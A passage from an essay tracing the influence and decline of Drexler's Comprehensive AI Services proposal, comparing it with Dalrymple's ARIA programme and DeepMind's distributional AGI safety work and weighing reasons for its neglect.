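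Drexler and Dalrymple also faced the same objection, the "bitter lesson" that general learning methods beat hand-built structure. Drexler replied that the lesson applies to building models, not to organizing their use. Dalrymple quotes the lesson approvingly in his first thesis and agrees that people can't list in advance every kind of thing in the world. He therefore asked ARIA's teams to design a common language in which AI systems and human experts could write the models together. Both men rely on learning and build structure around it. Anyone proposing a structured system faces this objection, so the similarity doesn't show that either took the answer from the other.

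The same caution applies to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Its premise, that general ability may first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills, is very close to Drexler's claim that general intelligence can belong to a system of services. But Tomašev and colleagues start with agents and ask how to govern the markets where those agents interact, whereas Drexler hoped to avoid relying on agents with broad goals. By 2025 companies were already publicly connecting agents, so anyone could have got the idea by watching them. Conjecture, an AI company, had announced its own version in 2023, in which many bounded, human-like systems would together produce superhuman results.

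In his biography, Drexler writes that the 2019 report "has contributed to current approaches" in AI development and governance. Dalrymple's early work supports this claim. For the wider industry, the evidence is mostly that its approaches resemble those in the report.

### Why CAIS faded

The closure came too late to be the main cause, because Drexler had changed his model and was publishing through another organization by early 2023. The hiring freeze is a more likely cause, because it began a year after the report and stopped the institute from recruiting anyone to develop its ideas. This is a guess, however, since Sandberg does not mention any plan to build a team around Drexler's work.

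Foundation models did more damage to Drexler's proposal. They made it uneconomic to train a separate system for each task, and general agents followed sooner than he had expected. This explains why people dropped his forecast and the idea of specialized services, but not why few took up the rest of the proposal, since general models made it much easier to assemble the planners and critics he wanted.

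Drexler's difficult prose may have put some readers off. Shah struggled with the report, and even Cotton-Barratt, who admires Drexler's writing, warns that it is abstract and dense. But Dalrymple's first post led to a £59 million programme even though it was a compressed draft full of unfamiliar mathematics. Turan and colleagues counted the difficulty of understanding his framework among its outstanding problems. The open agency post is short and clear but produced nothing on that scale.

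Drexler's reputation could have hurt him too. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's recommendation pointed out that a later review of seven futurists' 1995 predictions for the next 30 years ranked Drexler's last. He had expected molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and a large economy beyond the solar system by 2026. Another reader replied that in 1986 he had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade. A poor record with dates is a reason to doubt his forecast that services would come first, but it has little bearing on whether separating planners from critics makes AI safer.

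In 2019 Shah remarked that one person was working on Drexler's model, while tens or hundreds were working on agents. Part of the explanation is probably that Drexler gave other people less to do than Dalrymple did. Cotton-Barratt notes that Drexler says little about which technical or policy work would be most valuable. Dalrymple's plan needed a modelling language, a proof checker and test cases, and a funding agency could invite teams to compete to build each of them. Drexler also never settled on a name for his idea, and engineers who now divide a job among planners, critics and executors may never have heard of him.
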